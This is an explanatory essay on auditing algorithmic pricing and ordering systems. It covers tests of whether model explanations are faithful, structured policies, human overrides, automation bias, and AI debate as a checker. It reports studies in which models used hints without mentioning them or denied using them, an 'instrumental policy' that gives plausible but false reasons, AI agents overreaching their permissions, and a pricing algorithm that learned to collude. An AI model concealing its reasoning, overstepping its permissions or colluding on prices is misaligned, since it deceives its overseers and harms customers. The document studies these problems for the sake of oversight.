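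Young recounts that Yanda Chen and colleagues had used the same six kinds of hint in 2025 and found lower rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Their unfaithful explanations were longer than faithful ones, so detail does not indicate faithfulness. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used more of them but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This is worrying for anyone who trains a pricing model on profit. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that even denied seeing hints they had used.

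These percentages depend on the grading method. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Exam questions also differ from prices, and newer commercial models may do better or worse.

Still, the range suggests how much an auditor could learn by reading explanations. Suppose a customer's postcode improperly drives 100 of 1,000 prices, and the model mentions the postcode in 40% of those cases and no others. The remaining 960 explanations don't mention the postcode, but it drove 60 of those prices. Such an explanation therefore lowers the chance that the postcode drove a particular price only from 10% to about 6%. If the model mentioned the postcode in 90% of the 100 cases, the chance would fall to about 1%.

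The 40 explanations that mention the postcode are more than enough to start an investigation. Explanations are therefore better at revealing a common fault than at clearing an individual decision. But they reveal a fault only if the model mentions it fairly often. If the model mentioned it in only 2% of the decisions it affected, the auditor would expect just two mentions in 1,000 explanations and could easily find none.

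She can run a planted-cue test on the company's own model by requesting each price twice, changing only the postcode. If the price changes and the explanation doesn't mention the postcode, she has learned that the model uses it and that the model's explanations can't be trusted to reveal this.

Another kind of test changes the model's written reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four versions, in which a researcher asks for the answer without any reasoning, inserts an error, rewords the text or replaces it with meaningless filler. Suppose a model placing an order writes that the supplier needs three weeks to deliver. An auditor could change this to one week and let the model finish. If the order stays the same, the written reasoning probably didn't determine it, though the model may have corrected the error without saying so. If the order changes,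 the text affected it, but the text may still omit other influences on the model.

### A target that an auditor can read

A company can also give a policy a readable structure from the start. The network in DeepStock, Alibaba's ordering system, doesn't output an order. It outputs a target for the total stock of a product, and a simple formula does the rest:

order = max(target level − total stock, 0).

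Total stock includes shipments on the way. With a target of 560 units and a total stock of 350, the company orders 210. With a total stock of 600, it orders nothing.

A target is much easier to judge than an order. An auditor can compare it with expected demand without understanding the network. Suppose a product sells 40 units a day, the company orders every seven days and delivery takes five. Today's order has to last until the next one arrives in 12 days, and customers will want about 480 units in that time. A target of 560 leaves a reserve of 80 units, or two days' sales, which sounds reasonable, but a target of 2,000 would need a good reason.

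Xie and colleagues also tested a form in which the network sets weights on five demand figures. These are short-term and long-term past demand, short-term and long-term forecasts, and a constant. In the version that did best in their tests with Alibaba's usual training method, the weighted sum is the target. With invented numbers, the calculation might be

0.5 × 300 + 0.2 × 250 + 0.8 × 320 + 0.3 × 280 + 20 = 560.

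The short-term forecast of 320, with a weight of 0.8, contributes 256 units, more than any other figure. But the network can compute new weights for each product and date, so the auditor can't assume that a forecast 10 units higher would raise the target by 8. She also can't see why the weight is 0.8. Alibaba's newer networks have up to billions of parameters, and the formula makes only their last step readable.

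The structure does make training much easier. On Alibaba's past data, policies trained by the same method without either form ran out of stock on about 10 percentage points more days and held stock about six days longer. Xie and colleagues attribute such gains to human intuitions that prevent obvious blunders, such as placing a large order when stock is already plentiful.

However, they also write that the network can in principle learn to undo the formula. It receives stock levels as an input, so it can add them back into the target. Suppose it has learned to order 210 units whatever the stock. With 350 units in stock it sets a target of 560, and with 1,000 it sets a target of 1,210. The formula holds in both cases, but in the second the company buys 210 more units when it already has enough for 25 days.

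The network's "target" output may not represent what the company needs, despite its name. An auditor can test this by keeping the demand information fixed and varying the stock. If the output does represent the company's needs, it should hardly change, and each extra unit of stock should reduce the order by about one until the order reaches zero.

### Penalties for breaking known rules

Amazon researchers tried to teach sensible behaviour during training. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, began with rules that mathematicians have proved for the best policy in simplified problems. One of them limits how an order should respond to an extra unit of stock:

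−1 ≤ change in order / change in stock ≤ 0.

In other words, a company with one more unit in stock should never order more, and should reduce its order by at most one. Training subtracts a penalty from the policy's reward whenever the policy breaks such a rule:

penalty = λ × (size of the violation)².

If a policy orders 0.2 units more for each extra unit in stock, the violation is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.04 × λ. A larger λ gives the rule more weight relative to profit.

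The team tested the method on weekly sales from Corporación Favorita, an Ecuadorian grocery chain. They trained policies on data from 2013 that included no Christmas and tested them on about three years of later data, which included Christmas peaks and a surge in demand after the April 2016 earthquake. Using data on 1,000 products, they trained 200 policies with the penalty and 200 without it.

The median reward was only 0.06% higher with the penalty, but some policies trained without it failed disastrously. After the earthquake, one of them kept buying more as its stock piled up, while a policy trained on the same products with the penalty recovered. For one product that normally had at most about 300 units in stock, the two policies placed very similar orders within that range. Above it, the unpenalised policy's orders were essentially noise, because its training had never included such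 stock levels.

An audit that compared typical results would have rated the two methods equal. The auditor could have found the fault without waiting for an earthquake, by giving each policy a very large stock and checking what it ordered.

The penalty can't guarantee good behaviour, because it applies only to situations that arise in training. Maggiar and colleagues considered stricter designs. A network can be structured so that orders can't rise with stock, but they write that such networks are less flexible or hard to train. A company can also leave stock levels out of the network's inputs, so that the target can't depend on them. This suits only simple problems. For instance, a shop with ten yoghurts that expire tonight needs a larger order than one with ten fresh yoghurts.

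| Design | What an auditor can rely on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStock's formula | The order is the target minus total stock, or zero | The target may rise with the stock |
| Amazon's penalty | Nothing for certain, but violations should be rarer in situations like those in training | The policy may break the rules in new situations |
| A network whose orders can't rise with stock | The policy never buys more because it has more | It may buy too much at every level of stock |
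| A target calculated without stock levels | Each extra unit of stock cuts the order by one, until it is zero | The target may be wrong, and the form doesn't suit goods that spoil |

### The price of a policy that people can read

A company could go further and use a rule that people can read in full, such as "order up to two weeks' average sales, plus 30% before a public holiday". An auditor can work out from the rule itself exactly what it would do if a port closed, without relying on an explanation that might be wrong.

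However, a readable rule can't use patterns that nobody can state. A company that insisted on features chosen by people for the retinal photographs would have given up much of the model's skill.

In ordering stock, a structured policy may earn only slightly less than a direct one. Maggiar and colleagues used the Ecuadorian data to compare a network that chooses orders directly with a two-step policy. In the two-step policy, another network forecasts the quantiles of demand, then a newsvendor rule turns them into a target and subtracts the current stock. The direct network earned 0.62% more over 85 weeks and 0.85% more over 156 weeks that included the earthquake.

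The two-step policy isn't fully readable, because its forecasts come from a neural network. But an auditor can check those forecasts for calibration and redo every later step herself. Many companies might reasonably give up less than 1% of their reward to make that possible. But the comparison assumed that orders arrive immediately, and a direct network may gain more when deliveries are slow. In Amazon's earlier replay, which included delivery times, a network beat the best simple rule by about 7%. A company should measure the gap on its own products before deciding that it needs the less readable system.

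### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

If a network's skill is too valuable to give up, people may be able to learn some of it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and is stronger than any human player.

Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and prefers one of them. Its network represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these lists along the preferred continuation and along worse ones, then looked for a set of weights v that satisfied

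v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(worse) at every step,

where z is the list of numbers for a position and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. For example, if the lists are (3, 1) for the preferred continuation and (1, 2) for a worse one, the weights (1, 0) give scores of 3 and 1. Among the weights that work, the method looks for those with the smallest total size, ignoring signs. This leaves most of them at zero, so each concept draws on only a few of the numbers. The search has to exclude the case where every weight is zero, which would pass trivially. The resulting weights are a concept vector, a numerical stand-in for whatever idea made the preferred line attractive.

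To find advanced concepts, the team used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the concepts in two ways.

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should improve its play more than training on random positions does. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
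- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each concept vector from patterns in the network's response to human games, and then from patterns in its response to AlphaZero's own games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always allowed a closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Only about 17 of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The novelty filter compares games, not what players understand, so an idea that people seldom play could pass even if a grandmaster already understands it.

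In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a preprint of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether such vectors affect AlphaZero's play. They pushed the network's internal numbers towards a concept and checked whether its moves changed. AlphaZero got better at puzzles that illustrated the concept. This is good evidence that such vectors can influence play, but the test used strategic themes that humans had already named, not the new concepts.

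Four grandmasters then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts in words. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
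|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If each concept is one independent result, eight gains, three ties and two losses averaging 0.85 imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to be luck alone, but the evidence is much weaker than the published error suggests.

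The study also had no comparison group. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to look for strange moves, though the researchers think players at this level are less prone to that. The score may also understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. One player found the right move for a concept that involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost material, but missed a similar move after the lesson.

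The researchers themselves found it hard to say what the puzzles for a concept had in common. If the grandmasters did learn, they learned without a stated rule, as Polanyi's medical students did. Features that people can state, like those Delavari's team found in retinal photographs, are more useful to an auditor because she can ask whether they make medical sense and whether they might come from the camera.

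A company could try the same with an ordering network by collecting cases in which the network departed from a simple rule and was right, showing some of them to experienced buyers, and testing the buyers on the rest. This might make re-performance possible again. But a score of 47% would be far too low for checking individual orders. A buyer who has learned from the network may also have learned its mistakes, so her agreement with it would be weaker evidence than the agreement of someone who had learned from the market.

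## Human reviewers and the value of their overrides

Many companies let an employee override the system, replacing its decision with her own. She usually lacks the system's skill, so she can't reliably redo its work. She can still improve a decision if she knows something relevant that the system doesn't. An auditor needs to find out how often her overrides improve decisions, and whether those improvements outweigh the harm when she overrides good ones.

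### Private information and mere disagreement

A buyer may have heard from a supplier that a factory is about to close, or seen that roadworks have cut off a shop's car park. If the system has no data on these things, they are her private information. If she looks at the same sales history as the system and prefers a lower number, she is only disagreeing with it, and the system's forecasts from that history will usually be better than hers.

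Chen and colleagues, who described the petrol station manager and his pricing software, prove a version of this. If the software's error shrinks towards zero as it gets more data, while the manager's rule of thumb never improves, then letting him cap the software's price brings no benefit once there is enough data. His cap can still help if the software has a flaw that more data of the same kind won't fix, such as having no access to rivals' prices.

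Reviewers can sometimes notice faulty data even when they couldn't make a better forecast themselves. Chen and colleagues describe a study of a child maltreatment hotline where a technical fault fed wrong inputs into a risk score. Staff were more likely to override the score when it was wrong. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports a similar finding from a field experiment, in which loan reviewers added more value when they overrode an algorithm because its output contained contradictions.

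People often fail to separate what they know from what they merely think. Suppose the system forecasts demand of 100 units and a buyer would say 140. Her forecast may be right if she knows about a festival that the system has no record of, but 100 is probably better if she has only a hunch. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people tend to average the two forecasts with the same weights in both cases, arriving at 120, for example. In an online experiment with demand forecasts for 20 products, this habit raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, although they still couldn't see how it used them. Getting them to depart from the algorithm only because of private information reduced error by 34%.

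*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends that companies ask a person for an adjustment based on what only she knows, instead of her own complete forecast. The buyer would answer "add 40 for the festival". A complete forecast would also contain her random errors in reading the sales history, similar to the random errors in the judgments of Goldberg's clinicians.

### A test that swaps decisions

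A reviewer can be less accurate than the system and still know something it doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate this with

outcome = X + U + random error.

The algorithm has only X but uses it well. The expert sees both X and U but registers only whether each is above or below average, so her forecasts can be worse overall even though she is the only source of information about U.

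Their test uses pairs of cases that are nearly identical in the system's data. Suppose a buyer raised the order for one product in each of ten such pairs and left the other alone. If she has no private information, her choice within each pair is unrelated to demand, and swapping her two decisions should do just as well on average. If demand was higher for the product she chose in nine of the ten pairs, she probably had private information, since random choices would do at least that well only about 1% of the time. With more complicated decisions, the auditor randomly swaps decisions within pairs many times and counts how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

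Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, yet the doctors' decisions appeared to reflect information that the score lacked. The test can't identify that information, and it can give a false alarm if the paired cases differ in some way that the system could have used. The test works better for orders than for prices, because a discount changes the sales that the auditor is trying to compare.

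Even real information may be worthless because it wouldn't change the decision. Suppose a shop earns 10 by stocking a car part that sells and loses 2 if it doesn't sell. Stocking the part is worthwhile when the probability of a sale is above 1/6, and the system's estimate is 30%. A buyer has information that would move the estimate to 20% or 40% with equal probability. Her answer would improve the forecast, but the shop would stock the part either way, so asking her is worth nothing. If her information would instead move the estimate to 10% or 50%, the shop would drop the part at 10% and avoid an expected loss of 0.8. That would happen half the time, so asking her is worth 0.4 on average.

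Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, express this as

value of asking = average over her possible answers of (value of the best action − value of the system's action),

with both values calculated after hearing the answer. They tested the idea with a model and five radiologists reading 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. When the two kinds of error were equally costly, the cases in which a reader's answer improved the prediction more also tended to be those in which it had more decision value. When a false alarm cost five times as much as a missed case, only 7 of the 25 combinations of reader and condition had any estimated decision value. Among the tenth of cases where the reader and the model disagreed most, 97.4% had none. A company that sent its reviewers the sharpest disagreements would have wasted nearly all their time. This matters most for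 yes-or-no decisions, since almost any news can change an order by a few units.

### Zalando's price experiments

The most detailed evidence on price overrides comes from two randomized experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer with more than 50 million customers (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*). Three of the four researchers worked for the company.

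Zalando's software forecasts demand at 15 discount levels and picks a weekly discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who specialise in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then lower the price but not raise it. They always propose the same discount for every country. Their overrides affected about 7% of daily prices, and sales at those prices brought in about 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

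Zalando began with a cautious pilot. For each override, its software predicted the profit margin at the software's price and at the manager's price, then ranked the overrides by the difference. The pilot included only the worse-ranked half, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. Zalando grouped similar products into clusters and, without the managers' knowledge, blocked the overrides in a randomly chosen half of the clusters for 15 days.

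A larger experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. This time the company blocked every override in the treated group, whatever its rank. The table shows how blocking affected the products that managers had tried to reprice, with 95% margins of error for profit.

| Effect of blocking on | Pilot: worse-ranked half | Larger experiment: all overrides | Larger experiment: worse-ranked half | Larger experiment: better-ranked half |
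|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% | +14% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% | −27% | −50% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −21% | −51% |
| Profit | +237% (± 58) | −13% (± 17) | +11% (± 19) | −32% (± 22) |

Huelden and colleagues divide the pilot's change in profit by the size of the profit expected without blocking, ignoring whether that was a gain or a loss. In part of the pilot it was a loss. The published figures could therefore mean that blocking raised the overridden products' total expected profit from 100 to 337, or that it turned an expected loss of 100 into a profit of 137. The price figure is on a logarithmic scale, and as an ordinary percentage it would be nearer 36%.

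Blocking cut the pilot's sales by 65%, and 15 days is too short to show what Zalando eventually got for the unsold clothes. Managers often discount a product because they think the company has too much of it. The pilot may therefore favour the software for the same reason that a short ordering trial favours a policy that runs down stock.

In the larger experiment, blocking all overrides had no statistically significant effect on profit. That result is compatible with anything from a 29% fall to a 4% rise, so it doesn't show that the managers made no difference. The clearest finding is that blocking the better-ranked overrides cut profit by about a third, so the managers were earning the company money on those products.

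The results for the worse-ranked half are harder to reconcile. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the larger experiment had too little data to confirm the pilot's gain, but the upper end of the larger experiment's margin of error is about 30%, far below the pilot's 237%. The experiments covered different countries and dates, and the pilot's percentage may be calculated from a very small base. A company copying the policy should plan for the smaller figure.

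### When the algorithm grades its critics

Zalando's own software ranked the overrides, and the experiments then tested that ranking against measured profit. This is better evidence than a report that the software predicted lower margins at the managers' prices, which would have shown only that the software rates its own prices higher. In the larger experiment, the effects on the two halves differed by 43 percentage points, nearly three standard errors if the two estimates are independent.

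But the ranking can't account for information that the software's forecast lacks. Suppose a manager learns that a style has just gone out of fashion. The software still predicts strong sales at full price, so it puts her discount near the bottom of the list. A company that blocks every low-ranked override will block hers and never find out that she was right. The company should let a random share of the low-ranked overrides through.

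Huelden and colleagues think the software sometimes predicted that a manager's price would do better than its own because the software has to obey fixed limits, such as a maximum weekly price change, which managers can break. Some of the profitable overrides may therefore reflect a limit that was too tight rather than a manager's private information. Zalando could check this by relaxing the limits on a random sample of products whose prices no manager has overridden. It would also be worth letting managers choose different discounts for different countries, since the uniform discounts may have caused much of the harm from overrides. In both experiments, blocking overrides made discounts vary more between countries.

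### Where buyers know more

A field experiment at an American car-parts chain gives a clearer example of private information. The chain's buyers rejected more than half of a tool's recommendations to remove poorly selling parts from its shelves. For 12 months, the chain ignored these overrides in randomly selected stores and followed them in others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but increased it for growth-stage products. The gain on those products was more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* The overall effect was negative because most of the 30,000 parts were mature or in decline.

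This is probably because a new part has no sales history. While a car is under warranty, dealers handle its repairs, so the chain doesn't see the early demand. Manufacturers see that demand, and their staff talk to the chain's buyers.

*Introduction to the Special Issue* describes a later experiment by Kesavan and colleagues, at the same retail chain or one very like it, in which people used this knowledge to adjust the inputs to the forecast instead of the final decision. Profit rose by 4.92% on average, with the largest benefits for high-margin products, products with little history, and large suppliers. This fits the advice to ask people for an adjustment and let the algorithm do the rest.

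Seniority seems to be a poor guide to who has useful information. AICPA & CIMA's *AI or human decisions* (2024) describes a study at an American car-parts retailer, which found that generalists such as sales managers made better overrides than full-time inventory planners. Length of service and rank made no difference. Contact with independent store owners helped because they knew about local demand, though they may also have their own reasons for wanting more stock.

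Limiting the number of overrides can make people choose them better. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, ran a randomized experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese vending-machine company. Some couldn't override the restocking system, some could override it freely, and some could reduce the planned stock of at most two products per machine. Free overrides cut inventory by 1.95% but sales by 1.19%. Limited overrides cut inventory by 1.28% without harming sales, because workers picked better products to override. The gains were again larger for growth-stage products. They were also larger for experienced workers, unlike in the car-parts study, so a company should test whether experience matters in its own business.

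### Alarm that everyone shares

Alibaba's experience suggests that algorithms can outperform human buyers in a crisis, even though people read the news and the system may not. Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* describes a comparison between human buyers and algorithms on Tmall from August 2020 to November 2021. Humans could not override the algorithms' orders. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the algorithms had both lower stockout rates and lower inventory.

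During major disruptions, the buyers placed larger orders and still ran out more often. Large orders took longer to arrive because every retailer wanted more stock at once. One of the algorithms estimated how the size of an order would affect its delivery time and the share of it that was delivered. The buyers were reacting to news that everyone had, so their alarm gave them no advantage over other retailers.

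Part of the difference in shortages may come from the products themselves. Algorithms ended up managing all the slow-moving products while people concentrated on the best sellers, and shoppers in a lockdown are more likely to hoard toilet paper than toilet brushes. People also kept work that depends on private information or coordination, such as talking to suppliers and planning promotions.

Zalando (2026) reports a larger advantage for an ordering engine over professional buyers, including 22% more sales by value across about 2 million products. But this result comes from a backtest, which can overstate gains. Amazon's replay of its newest ordering network overstated that network's gain at least fivefold.

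### Overrides that come from habit

At the fashion chain Zara, a tool for setting clearance prices raised revenue by almost 6% in a 2008 pilot. When the company introduced it more widely in 2010, managers often ignored it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied seven clearance campaigns to find out why.

The managers had long set prices by watching how quickly stock would run out, and many continued to do so. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week needed to clear the stock was associated with a 2.3% increase in the probability that a manager would deviate from the recommended price, and each extra price the manager had to set was associated with a 6.8% increase. Franchise managers showed a weak opposite tendency, following the tool more when they were busy.

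Zara then changed the tool's display to show the revenue measure that the tool was maximizing, which had no significant effect on its own. After Zara added a reference point to help managers interpret the number, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4%.

The tool already had the stock figures, so overrides that follow those figures are unlikely to contain much private information. An auditor can run the same check elsewhere by trying to predict a company's overrides from the system's inputs and the reviewers' workload. If she can predict most of them, she has good reason to suspect that they come from habit. HKUST (2022) found that workload also mattered in Japan, where vending-machine workers ignored advice on which drinks to stock, mainly because following it meant more work.

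A visible mistake can also lead to many overrides. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that managers who believed AI had produced the forecasts made larger adjustments after poor ones. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of a system's quality.

### An override can cost the seller and help the customer

These studies mostly judge overrides by the company's results. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports on overrides that benefited customers instead, in a laboratory market. Pairs of participants sold the same product to 60 simulated customers, who bought from the cheaper seller and would pay at most 4. One group of 100 participants set prices themselves, another 100 could hand pricing over to an algorithm for a whole game, and a third 100 could take its advice and override it.

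The algorithm had learned to collude. It charged 4 as long as its rival did, and if the rival charged less, it dropped its price to 1 for a round. When both sellers charged 4, each earned 120 per round. A seller who undercut to 3 took all the customers and earned 180 that round, but only 30 in the next if both then charged 1. The seller therefore earned 210 over two rounds, instead of the 240 from staying at 4.

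Participants were 29 percentage points more likely to adopt the algorithm when they could override it, and many then undercut its prices. By the fifth and last game, the average market price was 3.12 without any algorithm, 2.72 where participants could only delegate, and 2.22 where they could override. An audit based on sellers' profits would count much of this undercutting as bad judgment, although it saved customers money. The participants played for small sums in a simple market, so the result is weak evidence about professional pricing managers. It does show that a company should measure the effect of overrides on customers as well as on profit.

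### Why reviewers approve bad decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. A prompt to approve a machine's action lets a person object without giving her a reason to. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to approve an AI agent's actions approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they were prompted about.

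Long periods without trouble make this worse. If a system makes one serious error in 200 decisions, its reviewer will learn that checking is rarely worth the effort. The Parliament Magazine gives the example of the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. It had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to stop supervising it.

An attentive reviewer may still have nothing to check the decision against. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, argues that people often can't judge the quality of an algorithm's recommendation and so fail to prevent harm. An experiment described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) found that adding a person can even reduce accuracy while making people more willing to use the system.

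People can also rely too little on AI. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, who found that radiologists gave an AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. The radiologists also treated the two as independent evidence, although both were partly based on the same features of the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a person or the AI alone, rather than to a person assisted by the AI.

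Approval in large batches combines several of these problems. At Zalando, a second group of managers approves the category managers' discounts, sometimes thousands at a time. They check whether the overall discount suits the country's business plan, but don't consider individual prices. Suppose a batch of 3,000 products has an average discount of 20%, and 30 of them are discounted by 70% by mistake. Correcting those 30 to 20% would lower the average by only half a percentage point. A manager who opened 20 products at random would have an 18% chance of seeing any of the mistakes, and spending ten seconds on every product would take her more than eight hours. Her approval is therefore evidence about the overall discount, but almost no evidence about individual prices.

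### How to test reviewers

A company can find out whether its reviewers help by testing their overrides as it would any other policy. When a reviewer overrides a decision, she should record her reason before anyone knows the outcome. She can choose from a short list of reasons, such as "news from a supplier", "local event", "wrong data" and "the number looks wrong". The last usually means only that she disagrees with the system. She should also record the system's original decision and the size of her adjustment.

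After the reviewer submits her overrides, a computer blocks a random share of them. The company should exempt urgent cases, such as a product recall, and count the exemptions so that nobody uses them to avoid the test. The auditor should compare the applied overrides with the blocked ones, not with all other products, because reviewers pick unusual products to override.

Random blocking is useful for orders too, because an override can hide the demand that an auditor needs to replay both quantities against. Suppose the system orders 175 units for the shop that loses 6 for each unit of unmet demand and 2 for each leftover, and a buyer cuts this to 140. If customers want 170, her order costs the shop 180 in lost profit, while the system's would have cost 10. But the till shows only 140 sales and nothing left over, so her order looks perfect. If the computer blocks the cut, the shop has enough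 stock to record all 170 sales.

Scoring overrides takes a lot of data, especially for individual reviewers. Suppose 25 reviewers each make 480 overrides a year and the computer blocks 20% of them. Assume, as in the earlier trial calculations, that profit varies between products with a standard deviation of half its average. Over all 12,000 overrides, the company has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 3% of average profit. For a single reviewer, the effect would have to be about 16% to have the same chance of being detected. Even if all 25 were equally good, the one with the highest score would look about 11% better than average by luck. The company should therefore start by comparing kinds of override, such as those for new products or those based on news from suppliers, and be slow to reward or punish individuals.

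The trial should also run for months. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports that when a pharmacy chain let local managers set prices, the managers didn't begin doing so until two months into the experiment. A two-week trial would have recorded almost none of their pricing decisions.

Blocking overrides can't reveal the errors that reviewers let through. The company can measure those by planting some faulty decisions in the review queue, such as an order with a misplaced decimal point, and removing them before they take effect. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, she probably misses many real errors of that kind too. Planted errors can show whether she notices obvious faults, but not whether she would recognise a subtly wrong price.

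The company should use the results to decide which cases go to people. If overrides help with new car parts and hurt with old ones, it can send new parts to buyers who talk to suppliers and leave the old ones to the system. Within a group, the company should favour cases where the reviewer's answer could change the decision. Shah and colleagues found that ranking cases by the expected value of asking a reader beat ranking them by the model's uncertainty when readers' answers could often change the decision. When the answers rarely could, ranking by expected value did no better than picking the cases closest to the decision threshold.

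Some random blocking should continue after that, because a reviewer's advantage can disappear. If buyers keep citing the same kind of supplier news, engineers may add it to the system's data, and buyers who still override the system because of that news will be counting it twice.

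## Using a second AI as checker when outcomes come late or never

Blocking overrides at random works because the company soon sees how the products sold. A company can't test a ten-year warehouse lease that way before signing it, and higher prices can reduce customers' loyalty long before the damage shows up in sales. For such decisions, a company could ask a second AI system to look for faults in the first one's argument. Researchers have proved that versions of this can work under certain conditions, but tacit judgments fit those conditions poorly, and two AI systems often make the same mistakes.

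### Information that no test reveals

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, divides what a model has learned into accessible and inaccessible information. Information is accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check will also report it correctly. Everything else is inaccessible, even if the model uses it. A company can check a forecast of next week's delivery times, but it can't check in the same way whether customers have begun to resent its prices, though a network that predicts their purchases may track this internally. A ten-year forecast falls in between, because a model that is right about next month may or may not be right about the next decade.

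In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint (2020) illustrates the problem by imagining a network that predicts the planets' positions in a world that never discovered Newton's laws. People there might also train it to explain the motion. But they couldn't grade its explanations against the true laws, so the training would reward whatever sounded plausible to them. Christiano calls the result an instrumental policy, one way a model could come to give unfaithful reasons. A siting tool trained like this would learn which arguments managers accept.

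One reader objected that the network may not contain Newton's laws, since ancient astronomers predicted the stars without them. Similarly, a network might use only late deliveries to predict which customers will leave, in which case it would contain no hidden knowledge of loyalty to extract.

Flint concludes that people can't establish a model's honesty from its inputs and outputs, and so need to look inside it or rely more on design, as engineers do with aeroplanes and microwaves. Christiano replied that designed AI systems currently perform far worse than those found by automated search, though AI may one day do the designing. Flint's account of the problem is more convincing than the proposed solutions, since nobody knows how to design by hand a network that matches the retinal models, and researchers looking inside those models have so far identified only part of what the models use.

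### One disputed step

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. The systems narrow their disagreement to one step, which the judge can check without evaluating the whole case.

Suppose a siting system recommends leasing site A instead of site B for ten years. Its case covers demand, cost and risk. The warehouse will ship a million parcels a year. Each parcel will cost 0.40 less to deliver from A, which saves 400,000 a year against 250,000 in extra rent. The chance of a flood closing the site in any year is below 1%.

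The checker accepts the claims about demand and risk but disputes the cost. The siting system defends its figure with claims about fuel, wages and journey times, and the checker picks out the journey times, which are based on lorries reaching the motorway in ten minutes. The manager finds from the company's delivery records that the lorries take 25 minutes. If the delay adds 0.20 to the cost of each parcel, the saving falls to 200,000, which no longer covers the extra rent. She can reject the case after checking one number, though she couldn't have chosen the site herself.

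Checking with a second AI works because an argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one false part. The checker wins by finding that part and loses if it attacks a true one, since the judge examines whichever part it attacks. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, in an idealised setting, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

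Debate can't supply evidence that doesn't exist yet. If the systems disagree about how many people will live near site A in 2036, the manager has no record to check. The systems may be able to reduce the question to things she can look up, such as building permits and how often past permits led to houses. She has to judge the rest herself, and feedback on siting comes too slowly for her to have learned much from it.

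### Reasons that don't fit into an argument

Debate is suited to checking knowledge that people reach by reasoning step by step, but not knowledge they gain by learning patterns from many examples. Barnes and Christiano (2020) point out in *Debate update* that experts are often justified in being 90% confident even when they couldn't write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check.

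Suppose the siting network picks A because of 300 weak cues that interact. Then there is no single step, like the one about the motorway, to dispute. An honest system would have to build an argument very different from the calculation that produced the answer, and defend every cue in that argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that an argument that people can check may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

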